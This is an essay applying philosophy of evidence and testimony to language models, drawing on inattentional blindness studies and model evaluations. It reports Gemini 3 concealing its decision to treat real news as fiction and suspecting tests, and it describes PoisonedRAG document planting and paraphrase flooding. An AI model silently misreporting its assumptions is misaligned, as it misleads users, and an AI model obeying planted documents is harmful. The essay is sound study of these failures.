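Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something in plain sight while attending to something else. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, ran the best-known experiment on it. People watched a 75-second video in which three players in white and three in black passed basketballs around. Each observer silently counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, kept separate counts of its bounce passes and aerial passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. Some videos showed everyone filmed together, while others combined separate recordings,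 which made the figures partly transparent. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, ending with whether the observer had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella).

Of 192 observers, 46% missed the event. With the transparent videos 58% missed it, and even with ordinary video 33% did. The rate was also higher with the harder count (55%) than with the easier one (36%). The gorilla was black, and 73% of those following the white team missed it, compared with 42% of those following the black team. In an extra test, the gorilla stopped in the middle of the game, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of twelve observers still missed it.

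Experts can be just as blind to unexpected objects when doing their own job. In a 2013 study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last set of scans. The study found that 83% of the radiologists missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, notes that other studies have used unexpected objects that matter clinically, such as a large breast mass.

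The closest human parallel to the hospital's model involves text. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 44 of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them flagged it. For the other 46, it described a normal eye examination in the middle of a description of the spine, and only 22% flagged it.

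That 22% probably understates how many noticed. The physicians were listing abnormalities, so some may have seen the sentence about normal pupils and left it out. The surgeon's summary has the same ambiguity. A fair comparison would give a model the same four reports and the same instructions, then ask it directly whether anything was out of place.

Psychologists use a similar check. In experiments by Mack and Rock, which Simons and Chabris describe, people judged the lengths of two lines while an unexpected object appeared. In a later trial, the same people ignored the lines and looked for the object. The amount of inattentional blindness is the difference between the two rates of noticing:

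B = P(notices | looking for it) − P(notices | busy with another task)

Some of the experiments on models have nearly this design. Pradhan and Goley's models caught an impossible confidence interval when reviewing it alone but relied on the same analyst in a workplace chat, and Hu and colleagues' models failed to use some facts that they could recall when asked. As in inattentional blindness, the models had the ability, but a different task kept them from using it. However, neither experiment used an anomaly as obvious as a gorilla.

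### What the blind observers knew

Researchers usually interpret inattentional blindness as a complete failure to see the object. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) challenged this with experiments on about 25,000 people. In the first, people judged the lengths of two lines that appeared for a fifth of a second, and on the fourth trial an extra red line appeared at one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told these people there had been a red line and asked which side it was on. They were right 63.6% of the time, though guessing would give 50%. We would expect that score if about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed.

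People also seem to be cautious about saying they noticed something. In another of the experiments, 29% of those shown an extra object denied noticing anything, while only 7% of those shown nothing extra claimed they had. In the researchers' statistical model, an unbiased observer would make the two mistakes equally often.

This resembles Villuri and colleagues' very small language model, which always answered "yes" even though its output scores contained information that this answer hid. If Nartker and colleagues are right, some of the "blind" observers had perceived the object to some degree but answered cautiously. If they were at fault, it was more for being too cautious than for having no belief at all, like Alice.

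The finding holds only for groups, because an experimenter can surprise each person only once. But a researcher can run the same model on the same record thousands of times, each time from a fresh start, so inattentional blindness should be easier to establish in one model than in one person.

### Breach or excuse

On Simion's account, the people who missed the gorilla have a good excuse, because counting passes used up some of their limited capacity. The results fit this, since people missed more when the counting was harder. People with nothing to count don't have this excuse, and in an earlier experiment by the psychologist Ulric Neisser and his colleagues, everyone who simply watched the video noticed the umbrella woman. Alice isn't counting anything, so she has less excuse than the people who missed the gorilla.

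Capacity isn't the whole explanation, because following the white team was no more work than following the black team. People following the white team may have been filtering out dark shapes, including the gorilla. That was a sensible way to do what the experimenters had asked. A filter can also be much less innocent, as with the professor who doesn't notice the Black students who raise their hands.

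Simion doesn't accept the professor's prejudice as an excuse, because other people with the same cognitive capacities notice the hands. Her account does excuse the observers who missed the gorilla, even though about half saw it. It requires that people of the relevant type can take the fact up *easily*, and something that half of them miss under the same conditions isn't easy to take up. Excusing these observers seems better than condemning them. The same standard would also excuse a model that uses the nurse's note in only half of its runs on the same record, but not one that uses it in 99 runs out of 100 and misses it once.

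Someone can have an excuse and still have done something wrong. Siegel, in *Symposium on The Rationality of Perception*, separates how well someone is doing rationally from whether they deserve blame. Someone who has all the information needed to solve a logic puzzle but reasons badly is doing worse than someone who solves it. They may still be doing their best, and blaming them would be pointless. On this view, a radiologist who misses the gorilla can fall short of a standard without being blameworthy. With this distinction, we can ask whether a model fell short without first deciding whether anyone can blame a model.

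### Siegel on attention

Simion's excuse depends on how much a thinker can take in. Susanna Siegel also asks why a thinker takes in one thing and not another. In *Can Selection Effects on Experience Influence its Rational Role?*, she describes someone who opens the fridge to see whether there is any mustard. They see the jar but close the door as unsure as they were before. The experience never affected their beliefs. Siegel calls this anti-selection for uptake and distinguishes it from discounting, in which a person sees the jar but distrusts the experience, perhaps because they know that they sometimes hallucinate mustard.

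Siegel argues that an experience can count as a reason even if it had no effect on what a person believes. Suppose a man has it on good authority from a friend, whose opinions he thinks too highly of, that the mustard jar is full. He opens the fridge and sees that the jar is nearly empty, but his wish for the friend to be right keeps the experience from registering, and he goes on believing that the jar is full. His belief now seems worse founded than it was before he looked, although it still rests on the same testimony. The simplest explanation is that the ignored experience gave him a reason to change his mind.

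An opponent could compare ignored experiences to beliefs that people keep in separate mental compartments, and argue that beliefs have no rational bearing on each other if they are never active at the same time. For example, someone might agree to meet two different friends at noon without ever thinking of both appointments at once. Siegel replies that an ignored experience can be active at the same time as the belief it fails to affect. She imagines someone who guides their hand by sight while moving a coloured block, but doesn't register that the block has just changed colour. This answers one argument for treating ignored experiences as irrelevant. It doesn't show that they always give reasons, but Siegel claims only that they can.

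She applies similar reasoning to patterns of attention. A hiring committee that is prejudiced against a group of candidates might notice only their weaknesses. Even if every weakness it notices is real, its conclusion that the candidates are weak is badly supported. Like the surgeon's summary, the committee's observations are accurate but faulty because of what they leave out.

Siegel uses wishful thinking to argue that epistemic criticism extends to what people notice. Suppose someone looks at a crowded picture and hopes that all the red things in it are square. If the hope made them believe this directly, the belief would be ill-founded. Suppose instead that the hope steers their attention so that they see only the red squares, and the picture seems to contain no other red things. The hope has then led to the same conclusion indirectly. According to Siegel, an ill-founded belief can pass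 its fault on to other beliefs because believing something is a way of endorsing it. Having an experience is also a way of endorsing a view of how things are, so an experience shaped by a hope can have the same fault.

This last step is controversial because people don't normally call experiences irrational. Siegel thinks this should change. Someone who disagrees could still criticise the committee's conclusion and the way it looked at the candidates, which would be enough to support a norm about taking up evidence.

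Siegel's case is most convincing when selective attention protects something the thinker already believes, hopes or fears. She mentions inattention caused by overload, as in the gorilla experiment, but her main arguments don't depend on it. Those arguments apply best to a model that sticks to an answer it learned in training because it passes over a document that contradicts that answer, or to an agent that registers only the results that fit its plan. They apply less well to a model that misses a mention of an allergy in the middle of 400 pages, because that omission doesn't protect any earlier view.

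### Where models differ from people

The word "attention" makes models and people sound more alike than they are. Alice can look away from a table, whereas a model's attention gives every token in the record some weight. But a small weight doesn't show that the model noticed the note. The observers missed the gorilla even though light from it reached their eyes, and in 1907 the neurologist Rezső Bálint wrote that light from overlooked objects arrives "completely at the visual sphere of the cerebral cortex". This difference between people and models therefore does little to strengthen the case that the model breached an epistemic norm.

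Control over attention is a more important difference. *The Epistemology of Attention* (Saint-Croix 2024) points out that talk of epistemic duties is often strained because people can't directly choose what to believe. They have more control over their attention. Birdwatchers train themselves to pick out a rare call, and lifeguards keep scanning for swimmers in trouble. A model can't simply decide to give a particular page more weight. It can copy out a passage or reason about it before answering, which brings the information closer to the answer, but a model that has to answer at once can't do that. This weakens the charge of breaching epistemic norms, at least against models that have to answer at once.

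For many failures, a juror is a better comparison than Alice. Saint-Croix uses a scene from *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury has heard from two witnesses. One says he heard the accused threaten the victim just before the body fell. The other says she saw the killing through the last two cars of a passing train. One juror realises that the first witness couldn't have heard the threat, because the train would have been roaring past his window at that moment. All twelve jurors had taken in both statements, but the other eleven hadn't put them together. A model is in much the same position as those eleven when it has the allergy in its context and has learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but still recommends amoxicillin.

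The fact that text stays in the context strengthens the charge. The gorilla was on screen for five seconds, but the nurse's note is available to the model for every word of its summary. If the summary is 700 tokens long and the model had an independent 1% chance of picking up the allergy at each token, it would miss it altogether less than once in a thousand summaries:

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

The model's chances to notice the note aren't really independent. The same parameters process almost the same text each time, so a model that misses the note at one token will probably miss it at the next. Still, the model has missed it hundreds of times, while an observer who misses the gorilla has only one brief chance. Forgetting is also less of an excuse for a model. Some psychologists have suggested that people see the unexpected object and immediately forget it, but a model can't forget the note in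 that way while the note is still in its context.

Language models also receive their information as sentences. A person watching the players has to do some perceptual work to see that the dark shape among them is a gorilla. A model reading the note "allergic to penicillin" doesn't have to do the equivalent work. It only has to understand the note and apply it, and the more explicit the note is, the less excuse the model has for failing to do so.

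But a sentence doesn't justify belief in the way seeing does. On Siegel's account, when someone sees a jar of mustard, the experience itself normally gives them a reason to believe it is there. If a model has no experiences, it has no such reason to ignore, and the note supports a belief only if its writer is trustworthy. Anyone who thinks Alice fails by ignoring her own experience should therefore reject the comparison. The difference matters less on Simion's account, because the table itself is evidence for Alice, in addition to her experience of it. The note could be evidence for a model in the same way, provided the model can have knowledge at all.

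Finally, someone else usually decides what a model sees. Alice can turn her head or walk around the table, but a model that answers a single question has only the text it receives. The hospital's choice to include a page can be a hint that the page matters. Similarly, a user who attaches a short document to a question probably has a reason, so ignoring the document is harder to excuse. The hint is much weaker when the software sends the entire 400-page record.

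### Agents that don't look

An agent can choose what to look at, but it sees very little without asking. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this by having them play Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. Rival civilisations can win through science, culture, religion, conquest or diplomacy, or by having the highest score. The agents played by calling 76 tools that returned text, and they had to call a particular one to find out how close a rival was to winning. They were warned in their instructions that a human player passively takes in the map and the scores while an agent knows only what it asks for, and were advised to check every 20 turns.

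The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5, checked only once every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 of their 23 games. In all 20 losses, the tool would have shown, at least 20 turns before the end, that a rival was threatening to win. In eight of those games, the agent never called the tool during the last 20 turns.

Infrequent checking is enough to explain those eight misses. If an agent checks once every T turns, and T is more than 20, the chance that a random stretch of 20 turns contains no check is

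1 − 20/T.

This is 33% for an agent that checks every 30 turns and 73% for one that checks every 75. The agents missed the warning in 40% of their defeats. They need not have become careless near the end to miss it that often, but they didn't become more watchful either, although a rival's progress matters most in the final turns.

Andrews and colleagues call the gap between what a player sees and what an agent has to request the "sensorium effect", and describe it as the clearest pattern in their records. Excluding routine calls such as ending a turn, each model used only about 1% to 2% of its tool calls to monitor the wider game. They give no figures for human players, and the gorilla experiments suggest that someone in the middle of a battle might well overlook a score in the corner of the screen. The study also doesn't show that more frequent checks would have saved any of the games.

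Still, the difference matters for the norm of uptake. A human player who overlooks a score on the screen resembles the people who missed the gorilla, while an agent that never calls the tool is more like someone who never turns on the screen. In Simion's terms, the agent is in a position to come to know that a rival is winning, but not in a position to know it. It has no evidence of the threat, so it doesn't breach the norm of uptake, though it can still be criticized for how it conducts its inquiry.

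That complaint is stronger against the agent than it would be against a person. People can often rely on movement or noise to catch their attention. An agent that has read the instructions has been told that nothing will do this for it, so it has more reason to check deliberately. Some agents wrote "Check victory progress" in their diaries of planned actions but failed to do it within ten turns. In a sample of 142 diary plans from 13 games, the three models with enough data carried out between 48% and 66%, counting partly completed plans as half. Changed circumstances can justify dropping a plan, but they are a poor reason not to check who is winning.

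The agent may also breach a negative norm. Suppose it last checked 50 turns ago and still believes no rival is close to winning. Its evidence is out of date, and it has no good reason to think nothing has changed.

Andrews and colleagues suggest that software could check on a schedule or automatically show the agent critical information, though they haven't tested this. An agent that then ignored a rival's progress would be much more like Alice, because the information would already be in its context. This could easily happen, judging by Engländer and colleagues' AppWorld tests, in which agents almost never used a command that promised the complete solution.

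## The comparison with human testimony

In Simion's example, George rejects Anna's expert directions to the station because he distrusts women. His case is closer to a language model's than Alice's is, because most of a model's input is someone's words. George also treats Anna badly.

### Missing evidence and wronging the speaker

George commits two faults, and either could occur without the other. If he ignored a street sign pointing to the station, he would miss good evidence but wrong nobody. If Anna were secretly a tourist guessing at random, he would miss no good evidence by disbelieving her, but he would still wrong her if he did so because she is a woman.

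In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls the second fault testimonial injustice. It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite clear evidence that he is innocent. Fricker holds that such hearers wrong the speaker as a knower, while someone who makes an honest mistake about a speaker's reliability does not.

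Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) helps explain what George refuses. On Moran's view, a speaker who tells someone something not only produces evidence but also assures them that it is true and takes responsibility for being right, much as a person who makes a promise takes on an obligation. Moran builds on Paul Grice's contrast between a photograph and a drawing. Even a photograph George finds lying in the street can show him that a station is there. A drawing gives him much less reason to believe that the station is there, unless he thinks someone is using the drawing to tell him something.

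George could therefore take up Anna's evidence and still wrong her. Suppose he has noticed that people who point right at this corner are usually correct, and he treats her arm like a weathervane. He complies with Simion's Duty to Believe because he now believes that the station is to the right, but he hasn't taken Anna's word for it. Simion treats Fricker's and Moran's ideas as explanations of particular cases, and looks for the fault that George shares with Alice and Dave. The Duty to Believe doesn't depend on Moran's view, which has a well-known difficulty. Jennifer Lackey objects that eavesdroppers receive no assurance, yet can learn as much from a conversation as the person being addressed.

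Researchers have applied Fricker's term to language models, sometimes loosely. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) uses it for Bengali sentiment models that gave lower scores to sentences that mentioned certain genders, religions or nationalities. This is a bias, but a sentence's sentiment has little to do with whether it is credible.

An experiment by Germani and Spitale, described in Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), comes closer. In one example, the model DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when no source was named, and at 0% when the source was "a person from China". Its written explanation cited the expectation that a Chinese individual would agree with the government. A stereotype about the speaker counted against the statement, much as in George's case.

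### Rejecting good evidence for good reasons

Unlike George, some people are justified in rejecting good evidence. Simion describes someone whose neighbours have an exceptional record of being right but all wrongly deny climate change. Their testimony is misleading, but it is still evidence. It outweighs the person's evidence for climate change, so the person can reasonably disbelieve an accurate report about it.

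She thinks such cases are fairly rare. They require either more reliable testimony on the other side or an overwhelming reason to distrust the source, and the excuse weakens as the person gains access to more evidence for the truth. Her extreme example is Ben, a character borrowed from Alvin Goldman, who lives on a secluded island where everyone has taught him that astrology is a good way to form beliefs. Because nothing on the island suggests otherwise, he isn't resisting evidence.

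Suspicion alone doesn't justify rejecting testimony. On Simion's definition, a defeater must be a fact that the thinker is in a position to know. George's belief that women are untrustworthy is false, so he can't know it and it can't be a defeater.

### The model that refused to believe the date

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, and it rejected the claim. By his account, quoted at length in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he showed it news articles, images and search results, but it called them all fake and listed the "dead giveaways". Karpathy then realised that he had left its search tool off. When he turned the tool on, the model searched the internet and accepted that he was right. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* adds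 that the model apologised for "gaslighting" him. Karpathy's posts are the only source for these accounts, though other users have described similar behaviour.

According to BusinessGhana, the model's training data apparently ended in 2024. Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.05 that it is 2025, and that a user would say it is 2025 with probability 0.99 if that were true and 0.01 if it were false. If the user says it is 2025, the model's credence should rise to about 0.84. If it starts at 0.001, it should rise to only 0.09. A model that doesn't accept the user's date may therefore be updating correctly from a starting credence that is too low.

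Such a low starting point would be hard to defend. A person who wakes from a long sleep can reasonably assume that it is still the same week, but a model can learn from its training data that developers release models months after that data ends and that people keep using them long afterwards. It should therefore expect the current year to be later than the last one in that data.

The articles and images may have added less than Karpathy hoped. If he was playing a trick, he could have faked ten articles as easily as one, so the tenth did little to rule that out. He didn't control the search tool's results, so the model had good reason to give them more weight. Without search, Gemini 3 was a little like Ben on his island, except that Karpathy kept giving it evidence from the outside world.

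The supposed "dead giveaways" of forgery don't excuse the model. The articles were genuine, so nobody could know that they were fake, and on Simion's definition the giveaways were not defeaters. But Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version of the model with a "stale system prompt" (outdated standing instructions from the developer). If those instructions stated an earlier date, the model had weighty but misleading testimony against what he said, and it may have been justified in disbelieving him.

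That excuse doesn't apply to the case that Alice Blair reports in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, and Blair asked the model to edit a newsletter about recent events. In its reasoning, which Google shows lightly summarised, the model decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. It then returned the edits without mentioning that decision.

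The problem was still occurring the following February. In an example from *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a question about who led the US Department of War, but it wrote in its reasoning that the news it had found suggested "alternate reality or satire". In another example, it treated the date given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested. This was a mistake because ordinary prompts state the date too. A stated date is no more likely in a test than in a real conversation, so it isn't evidence of a test.

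In these later examples, the answers did include the information. But if the reasoning reflects what the model believed, the model was reporting facts that it took to be fiction. The surgeon's summary, by contrast, left out a fact that the model may well have believed.

### When models believe too much

In *FutureBench*, models often adopted false passages, and in Pradhan and Goley's experiments they relied on an analyst whose statistics were impossible. These results count against concluding from the date cases that models should simply be more willing to believe what they read. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined whether models could at least ignore obviously unreliable sources.

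They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy documents. Each document came with a web address or other source label. The researchers told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. In one task, the only answer to a question came from an unreliable source, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In another, a reliable source gave a slightly different answer. In the last, the model wrote a summary from a reliable and an unreliable source, each containing its own facts. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction and the reliable one, where there was one, was *Britannica*:

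| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradicted by *Britannica* | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica* over fan fiction, but when given only the fan fiction, it almost always repeated what the fan fiction said. All the models could identify the better sources when asked. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models can distinguish sources by quality but have trouble not copying what is in their context. The models may instead have treated a poor source as better than none. That would be a bad policy for a question about a federal agency's budget, and it went against their instructions.

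In these cases the models breached the negative norm against believing things on insufficient evidence, if they believed what they wrote. A score that rose whenever the context changed a model's answer would count many of these failures as successes. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and some occasionally suspected that the facts were invented, which makes the test slightly different from ordinary use.

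Newer models also defer to unidentified sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a sentence to trivia questions attributing a particular wrong answer to "the verified source". This overturned 45% to 88% of the correct answers in seven of eight models. In most models, it had more effect than the same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which showed no increase in wrong answers in either case.

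Anyone can type the word "verified", and it doesn't identify who did the verifying. When Kumar and Chopra altered the models' internal states, they also found that trust in sources and trust in users were partly separate. In Qwen3.5, removing one direction from the internal states lowered agreement with wrong sources by about 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by only 17. A model can therefore learn to disagree with users who are wrong and still believe anything with the right label. George has a similar fault, since he gives more weight to the kind of speaker than to whether the speaker is likely to be right.

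### One document in ten versions

Someone who hears the same rumour from five people should ask whether they all got it from the same person. Suppose a reader gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, and each supporting document is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent documents multiply the odds by 2⁵, giving 8 to 1, or a credence of about 0.89, whereas five rewordings of one document only double them, giving 1 to 2, or about 0.33.

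Models don't appear to reason this way. For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built GroupQA, a dataset of 15,058 web documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave models up to ten documents that all opposed their original answer and were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document. All four models tested changed their answers more often when given paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer for 69.8% of questions with paraphrases and 62.9% with distinct documents.

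However, the distinct documents and the repeated paragraphs differ in more than independence. Automatic judges rated about three-quarters of the documents as weak, and one example of evidence against the diamond industry is only an entry from a reference list. Ten distinct documents might therefore contain less support than ten versions of one good paragraph. For Llama, distinct documents also worked better when there were only one or two. A single document involves no repetition, so some of the difference must come from the texts themselves.

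The models also could not check who had written each document, because Naphade left out the sources. A person given ten anonymous paragraphs might make the same mistake, although ten versions of one argument ought to make them suspicious. When the context already contained a document on each side, repetition had less effect, and Llama gave relatively more weight to distinct documents. Some smaller models still favoured the paraphrases.

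### Judging an argument by its author

Loi argues that having models ignore who is speaking and judge only what they say is the right response to these failures when readers can check a claim for themselves, as with a mathematical proof, but the wrong one for testimony. George can't see the station, so if he ignored everything about the speaker, he would have to trust a lost tourist as much as Anna. He needs to consider Anna's expertise without holding her sex against her.

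Loi also reports a preregistered experiment on how sources affect a model's judgment of arguments. It collected 2,976 ratings from six systems, presenting the same texts under different names. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average rating of 0.359 when the source was CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was the College Republicans. An argument about civil rights received 0.742 and 0.721. The effect of the source therefore depended on the argument:

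(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301

A general preference for Republicans would have produced a similar gap on both arguments. Loi's preferred explanation is that models rate an argument lower when it conflicts with the source's expected views. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the sources also differed in other ways, such as familiarity. It also had no version without a source, so we can't tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the College Republicans' name raised it.

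If Loi is right, the model confused who wrote an argument with how strong it is. One can reasonably doubt that an anti-war group wrote a case for stronger national security, but the argument is equally strong whoever wrote it. If the group did write it, its support might even count for more, since people rarely argue against their own side without a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned this way in an earlier, less controlled test, when it raised its rating of a case for loosening Germany's limit on public borrowing if the source was Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending the limit. In other conversations, it lowered its rating because an argument seemed out of character for its source. Loi's main objection is that the model never stated when a surprising source should help an argument and when it should hurt it.

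### Who is telling the model something?

When Anna speaks to George, she knows that he is listening and accepts responsibility for being right. A tool output usually involves nothing like this. A program that returns a laboratory result makes no promise, and ignoring the result wrongs nobody. On Moran's account, the model hasn't been told anything and is like someone reading a thermometer.

But a tool output can contain a person's words. The nurse who recorded the penicillin allergy was telling colleagues about it, and the software passed the note on to the model. The model is then more like the eavesdropper in Lackey's objection, who can learn from words meant for someone else. Overlooking the note because it is on page 212 isn't testimonial injustice, since it doesn't involve prejudice against the nurse. The model's fault resembles only the first of George's two faults, the one that matters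 for the norm of uptake.

Users address the model directly, but sometimes they are writing fiction, setting puzzles or asking what would follow if something were true, rather than informing it. A model that answers "London" after a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" may be playing along rather than expressing a false belief. Models also face invented situations more often than people do, because developers test them that way, so Gemini 3's suspicion had some basis. The people whom Mythos 5 attacked in AISI's replays were in fact invented.

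The wording of a statement should help a model tell information from make-believe. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented false facts to 18 fairly small models in 19 ways. Statements such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" persuaded the models less, which is sensible. But "Remember that London is the capital of France" was unusually persuasive, although a command to remember something is no evidence that it is true.

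Some of the text a model reads is written to deceive it. Kumar and Chopra describe an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which an attacker adds documents to a searchable collection to make a model give an answer the attacker has chosen. People face liars too, but a liar has to find George and speak to him to fool him, while a planted web page can reach every model that retrieves it. Naphade also warns that attackers could flood a model's context with paraphrases of one claim. A norm that required a model to believe whatever it could easily read would therefore be dangerous, so the word "undefeated" is essential to Simion's duty.

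Developers try to manage these risks by training models to give some sources more authority than others. As Kumar and Chopra point out, this training concerns which instructions a model should follow when messages conflict. Whose claims it should believe is a separate question. The model may be right to follow the developer's instructions, but the developer knows nothing about the surgeon's patient. The best evidence about the patient's allergy is the nurse's note, even though the model does not have to follow instructions in it.

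People also learn from experience whom to trust. If Anna's directions prove right three times, George has less justification for doubting her. A model usually has no history with its user and can't find out afterwards whether the user was right. The SMeL Test shows that models can recognize the reputations of well-known sources, but this is little help with an unknown nurse. A person who repeats Anna's directions can also refer a doubter to Anna, while a model may be unable to identify the source it relied on. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had most influenced its answer, it named the right one for only 26% of questions.

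Part of what a model reads is its own earlier output. George's case has no real counterpart to this, and the nearest thing is perhaps a person's old diary. Some models give such text special weight. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-4o committed to a planted moral view 90% of the time when the researchers presented it as the model's own past judgment, and 29% when they presented it as someone else's suggestion. The difference was much smaller in five newer models. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) also found only a slight preference, about 0.1 on a seven-point scale, for text labelled as the model's own. The models it tested corrected all their supposed earlier mistakes, regardless of who was labelled as the author.

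A model can still treat its own words as independent support. In one SMeL run, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that it shouldn't rely on a piece of fan fiction unless another source backed it up. None did, but its draft mentioned grants for local projects, a detail found only in the story. Its final summary then named the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program". If an agent saved that summary and reread it a week later, nothing in the text would show that the programme came from fan fiction.

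## Whether a language model can be bound by the norm

A stone complies perfectly with the norm against believing things on insufficient evidence, because it believes nothing. Write B(p) for "S believes p" and E(p) for "S has sufficient and undefeated evidence for p". The negative norm and the norm of uptake then require, respectively:

for every p, if B(p) then E(p)

for every p, if E(p) then B(p)

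If S has no beliefs, B(p) is always false, so S automatically satisfies the negative norm but violates the norm of uptake as soon as E(p) is true for any p. A stone in the rain would be at fault for not believing that it is raining. A language model without beliefs would also be at fault, whatever it wrote in the surgeon's summary.

The norm needs a condition on who is subject to it, or it would apply to stones. On Simion's account, a fact is evidence for a thinker only if thinkers of that type have a process that could easily turn it into knowledge. Stones have no such process, so E(p) is false for them and the norm does not apply. The Pyrrhonist is still subject to the norm, because other people with his capacities form beliefs all the time. Whether a language model meets the condition seems to depend on whether it can have beliefs, since knowledge normally requires belief.

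### Does the model have beliefs?

Shanahan doubts that a bare language model has beliefs because it only predicts sequences of text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistake the "redescription fallacy" and add that developers train models further for purposes other than prediction. These replies answer one argument against attributing beliefs to models, but they give no positive reason to think that models have beliefs.

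Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it survives rephrasing and respects logic. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France.
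- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as a believer would, in working out what to write.

Evidence on these conditions is mixed. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to 40–60%, so the probes had probably picked up something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark found that models can represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets their conditions. If none does, they think talking about models' beliefs isn't very useful.

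Suppose researchers had a decoder that passed all four tests. They could give the hospital's model the patient's record and use the decoder to check whether the model marked the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin" as true. If it did but left the allergy out of the summary, it believed the nurse's note and failed at a later step. If it didn't, it lacked a belief that its evidence supported, and the norm of uptake would apply directly.

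The four conditions also limit how much of its context a believer can ignore. A model that missed nearly every plain statement in its documents would do badly on accuracy and use, so it would have few or no beliefs about them. The norm would then not bind it, because it failed so widely. That seems perverse, but something similar holds for people. The philosopher Donald Davidson, on whom Herrmann and Levinstein draw, argued that we can't interpret someone as having beliefs unless most of them are true. On this view, a model can breach the norm by failing to use information in its context only if it usually does use such information.

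Herrmann and Levinstein say little about how a model's beliefs should change as it reads, which is what the norm of uptake is about. An argument by Grace Helton is more relevant. As Goldstein and Levinstein present it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, someone has a belief only if they ought to revise it in the face of strong counter-evidence, and they ought to revise it only if they can. So anything that can't revise its attitudes has no beliefs. A language model might seem unable to revise its attitudes, because its parameters stay fixed after training.

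Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to what they read. A model shown two worked examples often does better on the next question, though the adjustment disappears when the conversation ends. They suggest that the temporary states a model computes as it reads could be beliefs, even if the contents of its parameters are not. This helps with the case of the nurse's note, which should affect those temporary states. If Helton is right, anything with beliefs is subject to at least one epistemic norm, so granting that a model has beliefs settles whether any norm binds it. But Helton's obligation is to revise beliefs one already has. Even Nelson accepts an obligation of that kind, which is weaker than a duty to form a new belief about an allergy.

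An older experiment shows that a network can revise something like degrees of belief. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson trained small models on an artificial language for putting 200 items in order. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent at first. After further training on their own generated text, the models became more coherent and updated on new evidence roughly as conditionalization requires. However, that training changed their parameters, whereas the hospital's model reads the nurse's note with its parameters fixed.

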